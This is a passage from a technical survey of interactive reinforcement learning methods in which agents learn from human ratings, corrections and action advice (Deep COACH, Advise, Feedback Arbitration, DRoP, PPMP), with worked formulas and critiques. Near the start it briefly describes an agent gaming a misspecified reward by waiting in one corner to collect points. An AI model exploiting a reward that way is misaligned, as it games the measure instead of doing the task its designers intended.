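Two of the authors trained the agents on two tasks, slowing the game to give themselves time to react. Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but its behaviour changed only after many ratings. On patrol, it often stopped, and in some runs it lost what it had learned and did not recover. Deep COACH also had lapses but usually corrected itself after a few updates. The original COACH, with a linear model, failed to learn either task reliably.

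Ratings are also useful when reward is awkward to specify, as in the patrol. Arumugam and colleagues note that if the designer gave points for reaching each corner, an ordinary agent would learn to wait in one corner and collect points.

This small test covered five runs of one task and three of the other, with trainers who knew how the algorithm worked. Arumugam and colleagues left a study with inexperienced trainers to future work. The number of ratings is hard to compare with the roughly 1,000 per session in Deep TAMER's Bowling test because the tasks were different.

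### Ratings as labels for the right action

A rating can also simply mean that an action was right or wrong. Griffith and colleagues used the term "policy shaping" for treating ratings as direct evidence about the policy. (MacGlashan and colleagues use the same term for a trainer's habit of praising partial improvements.) Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, calculates how likely each action is to be right from all the ratings that action has received and the advisor's accuracy, C.

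Suppose the advisor has labelled an action "right" m times and "wrong" n times, and that before any labels the action was as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, each "right" label is correct, with probability C, and each "wrong" label is a mistake, with probability 1 − C. The chance of getting these labels is then Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ. If the action is wrong, the chance is (1 − C)ᵐCⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right is Cᵐ(1 − C)ⁿ divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the top and bottom by Cⁿ(1 − C)ⁿ leaves only the difference between the two counts, Δ = m − n:

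P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With an accuracy of 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Five "right" and three "wrong" labels give the same value as two "right" labels. An action without labels stays at 0.5.

Advise then multiplies this figure by the agent's own probability for the action. Griffith and colleagues took the agent's probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible Q-values for each action instead of a single estimate. The program repeatedly draws one value per action from these ranges, and an action's probability is the fraction of draws in which it has the highest value.

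Suppose the agent's experience gives "right" at the junction a probability of 0.4 and "up" a probability of 0.6. The advisor has labelled the move to the right twice, both times as correct, and has never labelled "up". Multiplying the probabilities from experience by those from the advice gives 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 for "right" and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "up". After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, "right" has a probability of about 0.56.

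This calculation allows both actions to be right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the advisor considers exactly one action right in each state, so approving one action also counts against all the others. Each action's weight is then C^Δ multiplied by (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δ values. In the example, "right" gets a weight of 0.64 and "up" gets 0.04. Multiplying these by the agent's own probabilities raises "right" from 0.4 to about 0.91. The agent learns much more from each label when the assumption holds, but if the advisor approves of several actions, their labels partly cancel out and the agent learns more slowly.

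### How Advise did in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. All ratings came from a simulated advisor that knew the best action in every state. They tested the methods on Pac-Man, using a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and on Frogger, using a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Each result averages 500 runs of 300 games.

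In the table, the first number in each pair is for Pac-Man and the second is for Frogger. Zero means the ratings made no difference to total reward, and a negative number means they reduced it. The numbers are relative to the highest total reward possible in each game.

| Method | All actions rated, 100% accurate | All actions rated, 55% accurate | One in ten rated, 100% accurate | Half rated, 80% accurate |
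|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

(The original table appears to have the settings of the two middle columns swapped. The pairing here follows the article's text.)

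Advise gained most from perfect ratings and lost almost nothing with ratings barely better than chance. With half the actions rated at 80 per cent accuracy, it performed best in Frogger but worse than action biasing and reward shaping in Pac-Man. In a shorter version of the article, Griffith and colleagues claimed more modestly that Advise performed about as well as the best existing methods and handled noisy ratings better.

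Advise had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the advisor's true accuracy in every test, while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect ratings. Griffith and colleagues replied that they could not have worked out the other methods' settings from the accuracy. Those settings are the value of each rating, how much each rating increases the ratings' influence, and how quickly that influence fades.

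These settings also explain why control sharing did badly here after doing well for Knox and Stone. One "right" label was enough to make the agent follow the ratings in that state with certainty, and the effect took 1,000 steps to wear off. Labels were wrong 45 per cent of the time, so the agent kept following mistaken ratings. Knox and Stone's version instead followed a model built from a complete training session, and the model's influence faded on a fixed schedule.

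Griffith and colleagues then enlarged Frogger to six by six squares and four cars, which gave 33,360 states, and left all settings unchanged. Advise still helped when half the actions were rated with 80 per cent accuracy. The other three methods had almost no effect, because their influence faded before the agent had time to learn the larger game.

### Is a count of labels a value after all?

In the longer article, published at the machine learning conference NIPS, Griffith and colleagues' central claim was that Advise does not convert ratings into rewards or values. An anonymous NIPS reviewer objected that subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones does convert them.

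Griffith and colleagues answered that Δ is a number, but that Advise uses it only to estimate how likely an action is to be right and never mixes it with the agent's estimates of future reward. This answer holds up in practice. Because Δ never enters the Q-learning update, the agent cannot accumulate praise by walking in circles, and nobody has to decide how many game points a "right" is worth. Action biasing also leaves the update unchanged, but it adds ratings to Q-values when the agent chooses an action, so the scale of the ratings still matters.

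The same reviewer doubted that the improvement justified so many labels, because an agent that received the advisor's knowledge as demonstrations could start from a good policy. Griffith and colleagues responded that criticising an action can be easier than demonstrating a whole task, and that people don't always know what to do.

### When the accuracy is wrong

Advise replaces several settings with one, C, but someone has to supply its value. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with an advisor that rated half of all actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. When they set C to 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than without ratings. At that value, the formula turns two "right" ratings into a probability of only 0.60, compared with 0.94 when C is 0.8. When C is 0.5, ratings have no effect.

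Setting C to 1 made the agent learn slightly faster than the true value did in these two games. But Griffith and colleagues warned that too high a value can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when labels are rare. If C is 1, a single "wrong" label reduces an action's probability to 0. If that label is a mistake, the agent stops trying the right action, and the advisor gets no chance to correct the error. They suggested setting C slightly too high rather than too low, and left estimating it during training to future work.

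Even a correct C does not protect against repeated mistakes. Advise assumes that the advisor knows the right answer and that errors are random, so more labels always bring more certainty. A person who misreads the maze junction might call the turn into the side passage "right" six times in a row. With C at 0.8, Advise would then give that turn a 0.9998 probability of being correct.

Ratings that depend on the agent's progress cause a related problem. Suppose a trainer calls the dog's detour "right" three times while the dog is still crossing green squares, and "wrong" once after it has learned to avoid them. Δ is 2, so Advise still assigns the detour a 94 per cent probability of being right, although the trainer now calls it wrong. A second NIPS reviewer raised the same concern with the example of a rat that is rewarded at first for approaching a chain, later only for touching it, and finally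 only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would still steer the rat towards the chain, and that it would have to learn the rest from its own experience of reward.

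## An arbiter that chooses between exploring, the learned policy and the advice

Advise counts the labels for every action in every state, so it has to recognise a state when the agent returns to it. In a three-dimensional game the agent receives only an image, and two images of the same spot are rarely identical. Lin and colleagues designed a method that replaces these counts with an arbiter, which weighs the advice against the learned policy by how far the deep Q-network's predictions are from their targets and how often its choices match the advisor's. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* (Frazier and Riedl, 2019) called the method Feedback Arbitration.

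### Two suggestions for the same step

The network is the DQN of Mnih and colleagues, adapted to first-person images and the game's controls. It passes the action with the highest Q-value to the arbiter.

The advice comes through an interface that Lin and colleagues call the Action Advisor. For each possible action, it asks the person whether that action would be good or bad in the current situation, then picks at random among those marked good. They chose this form because several actions may be acceptable. For example, if two corridors lead to the exit, the person can approve both. However, in the four-direction maze, the person has to answer four questions to give one hint.

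Mistakes in these answers make the hint less reliable than the individual answers. Suppose one of the four moves is right and the person judges each move correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In about 10 per cent of cases the person marks nothing as good, so there is no hint. When there is a hint, it is right only about 66 per cent of the time, because the person has often approved a wrong move as well as the right one, and the hint may be the wrong one.

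### The order of the checks

At every step the program calculates three probabilities, p_explore, p_conf and p_cons, and then proceeds in this order:

1. With probability p_explore, the agent takes a random action. The program consults neither the network nor the advisor.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two more random draws, which succeed with probabilities p_conf and p_cons. If both succeed, it asks the advisor and the agent takes the suggested action.
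3. If either draw fails, the agent takes the network's action.

The chance of following the advice is therefore (1 − p_explore) × p_conf × p_cons. With p_explore = 0.1, p_conf = 0.3 and p_cons = 0.8, the agent acts at random on 10 per cent of steps, follows the advisor on about 22 per cent and follows its network on the remaining 68 per cent.

The exploration probability depends only on how long training has lasted. It stays at 1 for the first 600 attempts at the task, then falls exponentially to 0.01 at attempt 2,000 and remains there. Halfway through the decline, at attempt 1,300, it is 0.1.

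While p_explore is 1, the program never reaches the second step, so the advisor has no influence on the first 600 attempts. This loses the early help that shortened the first trip to the exit in the small maze. Lin and colleagues found that in a typical run on the harder of their two maps, most requests for advice came after the random phase, and requests then became less frequent.

### Why nobody has to price the advice

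The agent in these tests lost 1 point for every step and earned 100 for picking up an object. With reward shaping, the designer would have to decide how many points a "good" is worth.

The arbiter makes this decision unnecessary. The advice only determines which action the agent takes. The network then learns from the points that action earned in the game, so a person's approval doesn't change the action's reward, however often they give it.

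The arbiter's calculations don't depend on the scale of the rewards either. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten and the Q-values grew in proportion, every squared prediction error would be a hundred times larger, but the confidence formula uses the ratio of two such errors, which would stay the same.

Control sharing also leaves the reward unchanged. In Knox and Stone's first version, the person's influence faded on a fixed schedule, whereas Lin and colleagues let it depend on what happens during training.

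### The confidence check

The formula for the confidence check is

p_conf = −1 / (ln √(l / l_max) − 1)

Here l is the network's current loss, the squared difference between its estimate and the training target, and l_max is the highest loss so far. The formula can also be written as 1 / (1 + ½ ln(l_max / l)), which makes it easier to see that the result falls as the loss shrinks.

The name is misleading because an agent "passes" this check when confidence in its network is low. The value is the chance that the agent listens to the advisor, before the consensus check reduces it further.

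| Current loss, as a share of the highest loss | Chance of listening |
|---|---|
| Equal to the highest | 1.00 |
| One tenth | 0.46 |
| One hundredth | 0.30 |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.18 |
| One millionth | 0.13 |

The chance of asking drops quickly at first as the loss shrinks, then very slowly. It reaches 0.10 only when the loss is about one 66-millionth of its maximum. An agent with a loss of one ten-thousandth of the maximum and full agreement with its advisor still asks at about 18 per cent of steps, or roughly twice on every ten-move trip through the maze, so the person can never stop advising. Frazier and Riedl kept only this check and replaced the random draw with a cut-off of 0.25, which corresponds to a loss of about one four-hundredth of the maximum in the formula above.

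### The consensus check

The second draw protects the agent from an unreliable advisor. The program compares the network's choice of action with the advisor's suggestion. If they agree, it multiplies p_cons by 1.004, and if they disagree, by 0.998. It then multiplies the result by 0.999 if p_cons was above 0.5, or by 1.001 if it was below, which moves the value slightly towards 0.5.

A disagreement therefore multiplies a high p_cons by 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.997, so p_cons falls from 1 to 0.5 after 231 disagreements in a row. Below 0.5 the extra factor slows the decline, and reaching 0.25 takes another 692. Recovery takes fewer steps, with 139 agreements from 0.25 to 0.5 and 232 more to 1.

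The formula for an agreement seems to contain a misprint. It takes max(1, p_cons), the larger of the two numbers, before multiplying, so a single agreement would raise any value to at least 1 × 1.004 × 0.999 = 1.003. A probability can't be above 1, and the jump would also erase the effect of every earlier disagreement. Lin and colleagues probably meant min, which would keep the value from rising past 1.

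With that correction, the long-run value of p_cons depends on how often the advice and the learned policy agree. When p_cons is above 0.5, it rises if they agree on more than about half of the comparisons. When it is below 0.5, it rises if they agree on more than about one in six. If the agreement rate is between those two thresholds, p_cons settles near 0.5. Two unrelated choices among four actions agree a quarter of the time, so an advisor who gives random hints loses only about half their influence.

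### What happened in the Minecraft-like maze

Lin and colleagues built a copy of Minecraft in which the agent could face north, south, east or west and had to find and pick up an object. After each action, the program turned the camera at random by up to two degrees so that the agent could not just memorise images. One map was easy, and the other had more and deeper dead ends. A simulated advisor answered all the questions, and no people took part.

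After each attempt at the task, the agent ran its learned policy alone, and the researchers recorded the reward. Each result is an average over 20 training sessions. The baseline was the same DQN without an advisor.

With a perfectly accurate advisor, the agent gained nothing on the easy map. On the hard map, it found the best route sooner, and its results varied much less from session to session. The baseline sometimes found a good policy by luck, but it often ran out of time first.

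The agent did best with the confidence check alone. Adding the consensus check slowed learning a little, as expected with a perfect advisor, because a half-trained network will often disagree with the advice and there is no benefit in distrusting advice that is always right.

The consensus check should help when the advisor makes mistakes, but the tests on the hard map did not clearly show this. As the advisor's accuracy fell, the agent with both checks seemed to lose all the benefit of advice. Lin and colleagues noted that a few attempts that ran out of time could pull the average down sharply. They also suspected that their simulated advisor's random errors did more harm than a person's mistakes would.

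At 50 per cent accuracy, where the answers carry no information, the agent performed about as well as the baseline. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that the method is robust, but a simpler explanation is that random hints lead to random actions, which just add exploration that Q-learning can learn from. The advisor was also absent when the researchers measured performance, so a bad hint could lower the score only by harming what the network learned. The test doesn't show how much harm a bad advisor does while the agent is still following the advice, which matters for a robot that can break something.

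The baseline and the agent with the arbiter also followed different exploration schedules. The baseline reduced its exploration linearly, so at attempt 1,300 it still chose half its actions at random, while the agent with the arbiter chose one in ten at random. Lin and colleagues had tuned the baseline's schedule to make the baseline stronger, so the schedule was not an obvious handicap, but some of the difference between the agents could come from the schedules rather than the arbiter.

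They did not compare the arbiter with other ways of using advice, because they considered the earlier methods unsuitable for three-dimensional worlds. They could set how often their simulated advisor answered, but they reported results only for different levels of accuracy. They argued that these results also indicate how the agent would perform when the advisor doesn't answer, since the program can treat a missing answer as a wrong one. But under that rule, someone who answers one question in ten and always agrees with the network would be counted as agreeing only 10 per cent of the time, and p_cons would fall towards 0.

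### A low loss can hide a bad policy

The confidence check assumes that a network with a small loss has learned a good policy. But the loss compares one estimate with a target that contains another estimate, so if both are wrong in the same direction, most of the error cancels out.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading the Bellman error, the average gap between an estimate and its target, can be as a measure of accuracy. Suppose every Q-value is too high by 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The target is then too high by 0.99, so the gap is only 0.01. If the Q-values are instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average gap is 1, although the estimates are just as far from the truth. With this discount factor, an average gap of 1 can occur when the average error in the Q-values is anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

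Fujimoto and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on standard benchmark tasks, where they trained networks to estimate the value of a fixed policy. The networks trained to minimise the gap directly had the smallest gap, but a more common training method gave more accurate values.

Inaccurate values don't always mean bad behaviour. If every Q-value is too high by 1, the best action still has the highest one. More accurate values can also lead to worse choices, as an example in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) shows. Two actions have true values of 2 and 3, and the network estimates 0 and 1. Both estimates are off by 2, but the agent picks the right action. After more training, the estimates are 2 and 1. The first is now exact and the second is no worse, but the agent picks the wrong action. In the Atari game Breakout, a DQN averaging over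 400 points may drop to around 200 after further training.

#### Before the first reward

The loss is least informative at the start, when advice is most useful. In the small maze, all Q-values are 0 until the agent first reaches the exit, so every prediction matches its target and the loss is 0. A network starts with small random estimates instead, but *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a long run without reward drives them all towards 0, and that the network can then produce the right output without learning anything about how one state leads to another.

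The arbiter would treat this shrinking loss as growing confidence and ask for less advice. The penalty of 1 point per step doesn't prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that has never found the object can reduce its loss to 0 by giving every action a value of −100, because −1 + 0.99 × (−100) is also −100. When the agent finally finds the object, the loss jumps and the chance of listening rises again. In the tests, the 600 random attempts may have hidden this weakness, because they gave the agent many chances to find the object before the confidence check began.

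#### Experience that someone else chose

The loss also covers only the steps in the agent's memory. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identically built networks on 57 Atari games. The active network played, and both learned from its experience in the same order. The passive network generally played much worse. The two gave similar values to the actions that the active network usually took, but after 100 million steps their highest-valued actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average.

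An agent that mostly follows advice has a problem similar to the passive network's. Its memory contains many advised actions and few alternatives, so a low loss is weak evidence about how it might act without advice. The arbiter reduces this risk by letting the network act on some steps, which exposes its mistakes. In the Atari tests, the gap between the active and passive networks also narrowed when the active network took more random actions.

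#### When the loss is informative

Some evidence supports using prediction errors. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reports a test with 30 Q-learning agents that had each trained on 1,000 games of Pac-Man. Agents with smaller errors, relative to their Q-values, tended to score higher when they played alone, with a correlation of −0.66. But these agents had the same settings and amount of training, whereas an arbiter has to compare one agent with its own past while its experience and targets keep changing.

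Romac and Béraud (2019) found no such match between loss and success in a small Minecraft study, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning vs Deep Q-Learning*. They trained three networks to cross a path surrounded by lava, and the one that took longest to bring its loss close to 0 was also the first to succeed in every evaluation attempt. This is a counterexample, but with only three networks and two tasks, it is little evidence of how often loss and success diverge.

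Researchers still use prediction errors to find gaps in what an agent knows. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) chooses which demonstrations to request from an expert based on the average error over an attempt. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) steers exploration towards large errors, though it warns that such training is hard to keep stable. Both methods assume that a large error means there is something left to learn. The arbiter also assumes that a small error means the agent has learned enough, which is less reliable.

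If the outcome is partly random, the loss can stay high even after the agent has learned an action's value. Suppose an action ends the task and gives 0 or 10 points with equal probability. The correct Q-value is 5, but each reward differs from it by 5, so the squared loss stays at 25. If the highest loss was 100, the agent keeps listening to the advice with a probability of 0.59, even though it has nothing more to learn about this action.

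The formula has two further problems. Since l_max never falls, a single spike to a hundred times the usual loss leaves the chance of listening at about 0.30, even if the agent has learned nothing in the meantime. The formula also uses one loss for the whole network, so the agent is as likely to ask in a corridor it knows well as in one it has never seen. Other measures of confidence depend on the current state.

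### Disagreement doesn't show who is wrong

The consensus check has a similar weakness. With four actions to choose from, an untrained network and a perfect advisor agree about a quarter of the time, as do a perfect network and an advisor who answers at random. In both cases p_cons settles near 0.5, although the agent should follow the first advisor and ignore the second.

The Action Advisor and the network can also disagree when both are right. If two actions are equally good, the Action Advisor picks one at random and matches the network's choice only half the time. With three good actions, it matches only a third of the time, and p_cons again drifts towards 0.5. The program already has the person's answers, so it could avoid this by checking whether the network's choice is among all the actions the person marked as good.

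A consistent mistake in one place causes the opposite problem. Suppose a person misreads the maze junction every time but gives correct hints on the other nine squares of the route. A well-trained network's output matches this person's hints about 90 per cent of the time, so p_cons stays near 1. Whenever the agent asks at the junction, it gets the wrong hint and follows it.

The algorithm asks the advisor only after both draws succeed, and Lin and colleagues don't specify whether it updates p_cons on other steps. If it doesn't, a low p_cons rises slowly because the advisor is rarely asked. With p_conf at 0.3, raising p_cons from 0.25 to 0.5 would take about 1,300 non-exploratory steps, even if the advisor and the network agreed every time. Comparing their choices at every step would avoid the delay, but the advisor would have to answer far more questions.

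### Finding these faults in a training log

The most useful entry in the log is the learned policy's score without advice or exploration, measured at regular intervals. *Horizon* (2018), which describes Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, also presents evaluating the policy as more useful than tracking the loss, although the platform statistically estimates how well a newly trained model would perform. A loss that grows without limit is still worth watching for, because it shows that the training settings are too aggressive.

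The log should also record the loss, l_max, all three probabilities and the source of each action. Together, these entries help distinguish faults that look alike in the loss or p_cons alone.

| Fault | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| The agent has not found any reward | The loss and the number of requests fall although no attempt has succeeded; both jump after the first success |
| The loss is low but the policy is bad | The score without advice stalls or drops while the loss stays low |
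| One spike has distorted the scale | l_max jumps once, and p_conf stays lower afterwards although the loss has returned to its earlier level |
| The outcome is partly random | The loss levels off and requests continue although the score has stopped improving at a high level |
| The policy is wrong and the advisor is right | p_cons falls while the score without advice is poor, and advised actions lead to more reward |
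| The advisor is wrong and the policy is right | p_cons falls or stays low while the score without advice is good, and advised actions lead to less reward |
| Several actions are good | p_cons stays near 0.5, but the person usually marks the network's choice as good |
| The advisor keeps making the same mistake | p_cons stays near 1, but the disagreements cluster in one place |

The designer can use the arbiter's random draws to test whether advised actions lead to more reward. Among steps with the same probability of listening, chance alone determines whether the agent follows the advisor or the network, so a difference in the average reward that follows, over many such steps, reflects the quality of the advice. Comparing all advised steps with all others would be misleading, because the agent asks for advice more often early in training, when it plays badly anyway.

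## Weighing the policy's confidence against the advisor's reliability

Lin and colleagues' arbiter scores the policy and the advisor each only as a whole, and Griffith and colleagues' Advise requires the advisor's accuracy C in advance. Other rules evaluate the two suggestions in the current state or estimate the advisor's reliability while the agent is working.

### Comparing the values of the two actions

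Under the simplest rule, the agent compares its Q-values for its own choice and the advised action, then takes the action with the higher value. In plain Q-learning, this rule never prefers the advice. The policy's action is by definition the one with the highest Q-value, so the advised action can at best tie with it.

The comparison becomes informative when the policy and the values come from separate networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) uses it in an actor-critic method called Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies, or PPMP. The actor proposes an action. Another network, the predictor, has learned from a person's earlier corrections and proposes what the corrected action would probably be. The critic estimates the Q-value of both actions, and the program continues with the action that has the higher estimate.

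An untrained critic can't make this choice, so Scholten and colleagues switched the comparison on only after 4,000 steps, or 20 attempts at their pendulum task. A wide range of start times worked when tested on that task. A critic usually learns faster than an actor, so it can score a good correction highly before the actor can produce one. As the actor improves, the critic more often scores the actor's own proposals above the old corrections, so the corrections lose influence without a fixed schedule.

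If the critic overrates a bad correction, the agent tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. But if the critic underrates a good correction, the agent doesn't try it and may never discover the mistake.

### Learning how much to trust a demonstrator

An agent can also record how well it does when it follows each source. Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, did this with demonstrations recorded before training. Their method, DRoP, first trains a classifier to predict which action the demonstrator would take, so it can suggest actions even in states the demonstrator never visited.

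An earlier method, CHAT, also used such a classifier and followed its prediction whenever the classifier's certainty passed a threshold, which had to be tuned by hand. But this certainty measures how predictable the demonstrator was, so CHAT would copy a demonstrator who always takes the wrong turn at the maze junction.

DRoP instead learns a confidence C(s) for each source in each state. One confidence belongs to the demonstrations and the other to the agent's Q-values. After every action, the program updates only the source that chose it:

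C(s) ← (1 − F) × C(s) + F × [ r + γ C(s′) ]

This resembles the Q-learning update. C(s) estimates the future reward from following one source from state s onwards. For the agent's own Q-values, F is the learning rate α. For the demonstrations, in the variant that scored best, F is α multiplied by the classifier's certainty. Suppose C(s) is 4, the reward is 1, C(s′) is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2. The new estimate in brackets is 5.5. If the classifier is 90 per cent certain, F is 0.18 and C(s) rises to 4.27. If it is 50 per cent certain, C(s) rises only to 4.15.

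Unlike the consensus check, DRoP can detect a consistent mistake, because reward determines its confidence. The demonstrator's wrong turn leads to less reward, so confidence in the demonstrations falls at the junction but can stay high elsewhere.

#### Choosing between the two confidences

Wang and Taylor tested three ways of using these confidence values. One, the hard rule, follows the source with the higher confidence, which can commit the agent to a source too early. If both confidences start at 0 and every step earns a point, the first source the agent tries in a state gains the higher confidence, and the agent doesn't try the other until something goes wrong.

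The soft rule picks a source at random, with better odds for the more trusted one. It divides both confidences by the larger of their absolute values, which gives p for the demonstrations and q for the agent's own policy. The chance of following the demonstrations is then

P = (tanh p + 1) / (tanh p + tanh q + 2)

where tanh is a function that keeps its result between −1 and 1. Wang and Taylor wrote that this chance is almost zero when confidence in the demonstrations is very low, but their formula doesn't allow that. If p is 0.01 and q is 1, the agent still follows the demonstrations 36 per cent of the time. Even with p at −1 and q at 1, the figure is 12 per cent.

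The mixed rule avoids most of this by using the soft rule with a small probability ε and the hard rule otherwise. With ε at 0.1, a source with very low confidence would be used for at most a few per cent of decisions. The mixed rule reached the highest final scores in both test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing a version of Super Mario. The printed pseudocode for this rule appears to swap the two sources' probabilities.

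#### Good and bad demonstrations

Programs of different skill provided the demonstrations for the main tests. The table shows the results for the pole, each averaged over ten training runs. Without demonstrations, the agent's final score was 951.

| Demonstrator's average performance | Agent's final score | Share of actions taken from the demonstrations at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (random actions) | 942 | 2% |
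| 217 | 1,453 | 12% |
| 435 | 1,765 | 17% |
| 613 | 2,080 | 21% |
| 821 | 2,411 | 32% |

Random demonstrations did almost no lasting harm because the agent learned to ignore them. They slightly lowered its initial scores, since the agent has to follow bad advice for a while to discover that it is bad. When the agent received all five sets of demonstrations at once, it took 23 per cent of its actions from the best set and 2 per cent from the random one. Its final score was 2,286, compared with 983 for CHAT with the same mixture.

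The agent can also use the confidences to decide when to ask for more help. In Mario, Wang and Taylor had the agent request 20 further actions whenever confidence in the demonstrations was below average in its current surroundings. One of them gave 623 seconds of ordinary demonstrations and 348 seconds of requested ones. The requested demonstrations improved the agent's initial score by 1,214 points, compared with 862 for the ordinary ones, and led to a slightly higher final score. These results come from a single expert who knew the method, so they are weak evidence of what other people would achieve.

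DRoP still needs reward to distinguish between the sources. In the small maze, both confidences stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the exit, so the hard rule breaks the tie at random. Until then, the agent follows the demonstrations about half the time, which is better than with the loss check in the same situation.

### Moving an action towards the advice

Some actions are quantities, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. An agent doesn't have to choose between its own action and the advisor's here, because it can do something in between. In PPMP, the person presses one of two keys to say that the action should be larger or smaller. The program decides how far to move it:

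new action = proposed action + (c₀ + c₁ × G) × h

Here h is 1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 if the person says nothing. The constants c₀ and c₁ set the smallest correction and the additional range. G lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how uncertain the policy is compared with the person:

G = policy variance / (policy variance + feedback variance)

The ratio comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. To estimate the policy's variance, Scholten and colleagues gave the actor ten output layers that each produce an action. When the ten actions differ widely, the policy is uncertain and the correction is large. The designer sets the feedback variance as a constant.

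In the experiments, c₀ was a quarter of the full range of the action and c₁ was half of it. Suppose a steering action runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), the agent proposes −0.6 and the person presses "more". If G is close to 1, the program raises the action by about 1.5, to 0.9. If G is 0.5, the program raises it by 1, to 0.4. If G is close to 0, the program still raises it by about 0.5, to −0.1. This minimum change, c₀, keeps an overconfident policy from cancelling the advice and lets the person see that the key press had an effect.

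The chosen feedback variance was only 0.00000001. At that value, G falls to 0.5 only when the standard deviation of the ten proposals drops to about 0.0001, and it is still 0.99 at a standard deviation of 0.001. Corrections therefore stay close to their maximum until the proposals are nearly identical. The formula could transfer control gradually, but with these settings most of the gradual change has to come from people giving fewer corrections and from the critic's comparison.

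#### Results with programs and with people

Scholten and colleagues tested PPMP on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving a car out of a valley and landing a spacecraft. A simulated advisor compared the agent's action with that of a fully trained policy and gave a correction only if the difference was large enough. PPMP learned faster and reached better final performance than DDPG, the actor-critic method it builds on, which received no advice. It also beat D-COACH, which learns only from corrections and is a different algorithm from Deep COACH.

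The methods differed more when some corrections were wrong. D-COACH failed when more than 10 per cent of the corrections pointed the wrong way, while PPMP learned almost as fast as before. D-COACH follows the person's corrections, but PPMP also learns from the task's reward, so it can discover that a corrected action was worse.

In another test, the simulated advisor knew how to fly the spacecraft but not how to land it. PPMP learned to land anyway. The advice brought the agent to the part of the task where it could learn the rest from reward.

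Three people aged 20 to 30 then trained the agents, each completing four recorded runs per method. PPMP again learned quickly and reached a high final score. D-COACH received many corrections but failed because they were inconsistent. In the car task, PPMP's performance sometimes dropped after an early success, and Scholten and colleagues suspected the participants had assumed training was finished. PPMP doesn't account for a person's reaction time, which would matter in faster tasks. Three participants are too few to show how much results vary between people.

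### Inferring what kind of advisor it is

PPMP treats the person's precision as a fixed number. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) instead treats the advisor's reliability as an unknown fact about the world, which the agent infers from the advice it gets.

Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent has a complete model of the task, including the chance of every outcome and the reward for it, and it computes its policy before it starts rather than learning the task from scratch. But it lacks information about the current state. In Tag, one of the test tasks, the agent chases an opponent around a grid, usually without seeing where the opponent is. The agent keeps a probability for each position the opponent could be in and revises these probabilities after every observation. Asmar and Kochenderfer added the advisor's type to the unknowns.

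#### One update by hand

Each advisor type has a number λ, and an advisor of that type suggests action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(λ × Q(s, a)). An advisor with λ = 0 suggests every action equally often. As λ grows, the advisor suggests the best action more often. In the experiments, the agent considered five types, with λ equal to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 3. A random advisor suggests each with probability 0.33. An advisor with λ = 1 suggests them with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and one with λ = 5 suggests the best action more than 99 per cent of the time.

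To keep the example small, suppose only two types are possible, random and λ = 1, and the agent considers them equally likely. The advisor now suggests the worst action. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advisor is random becomes

(0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.09) = 0.79

A second suggestion of the worst action would raise the probability to 0.93. If the advisor had suggested the best action the first time, the probability would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.33. Good advice changes the belief less than bad advice because a random advisor also suggests the best action a third of the time. About two suggestions of the best action would offset one suggestion of the worst.

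The reliability of each advisor type depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten, the Q-values would be 50, 40 and 30, and an advisor with λ = 1 would be almost perfect. A set of types that suits one task may therefore be useless in another.

#### Learning about the world and the advisor at once

The example assumed that the agent knows the state. In Tag it doesn't, so a surprising suggestion can mean either that the advisor is unreliable or that the opponent isn't where the agent thinks it is.

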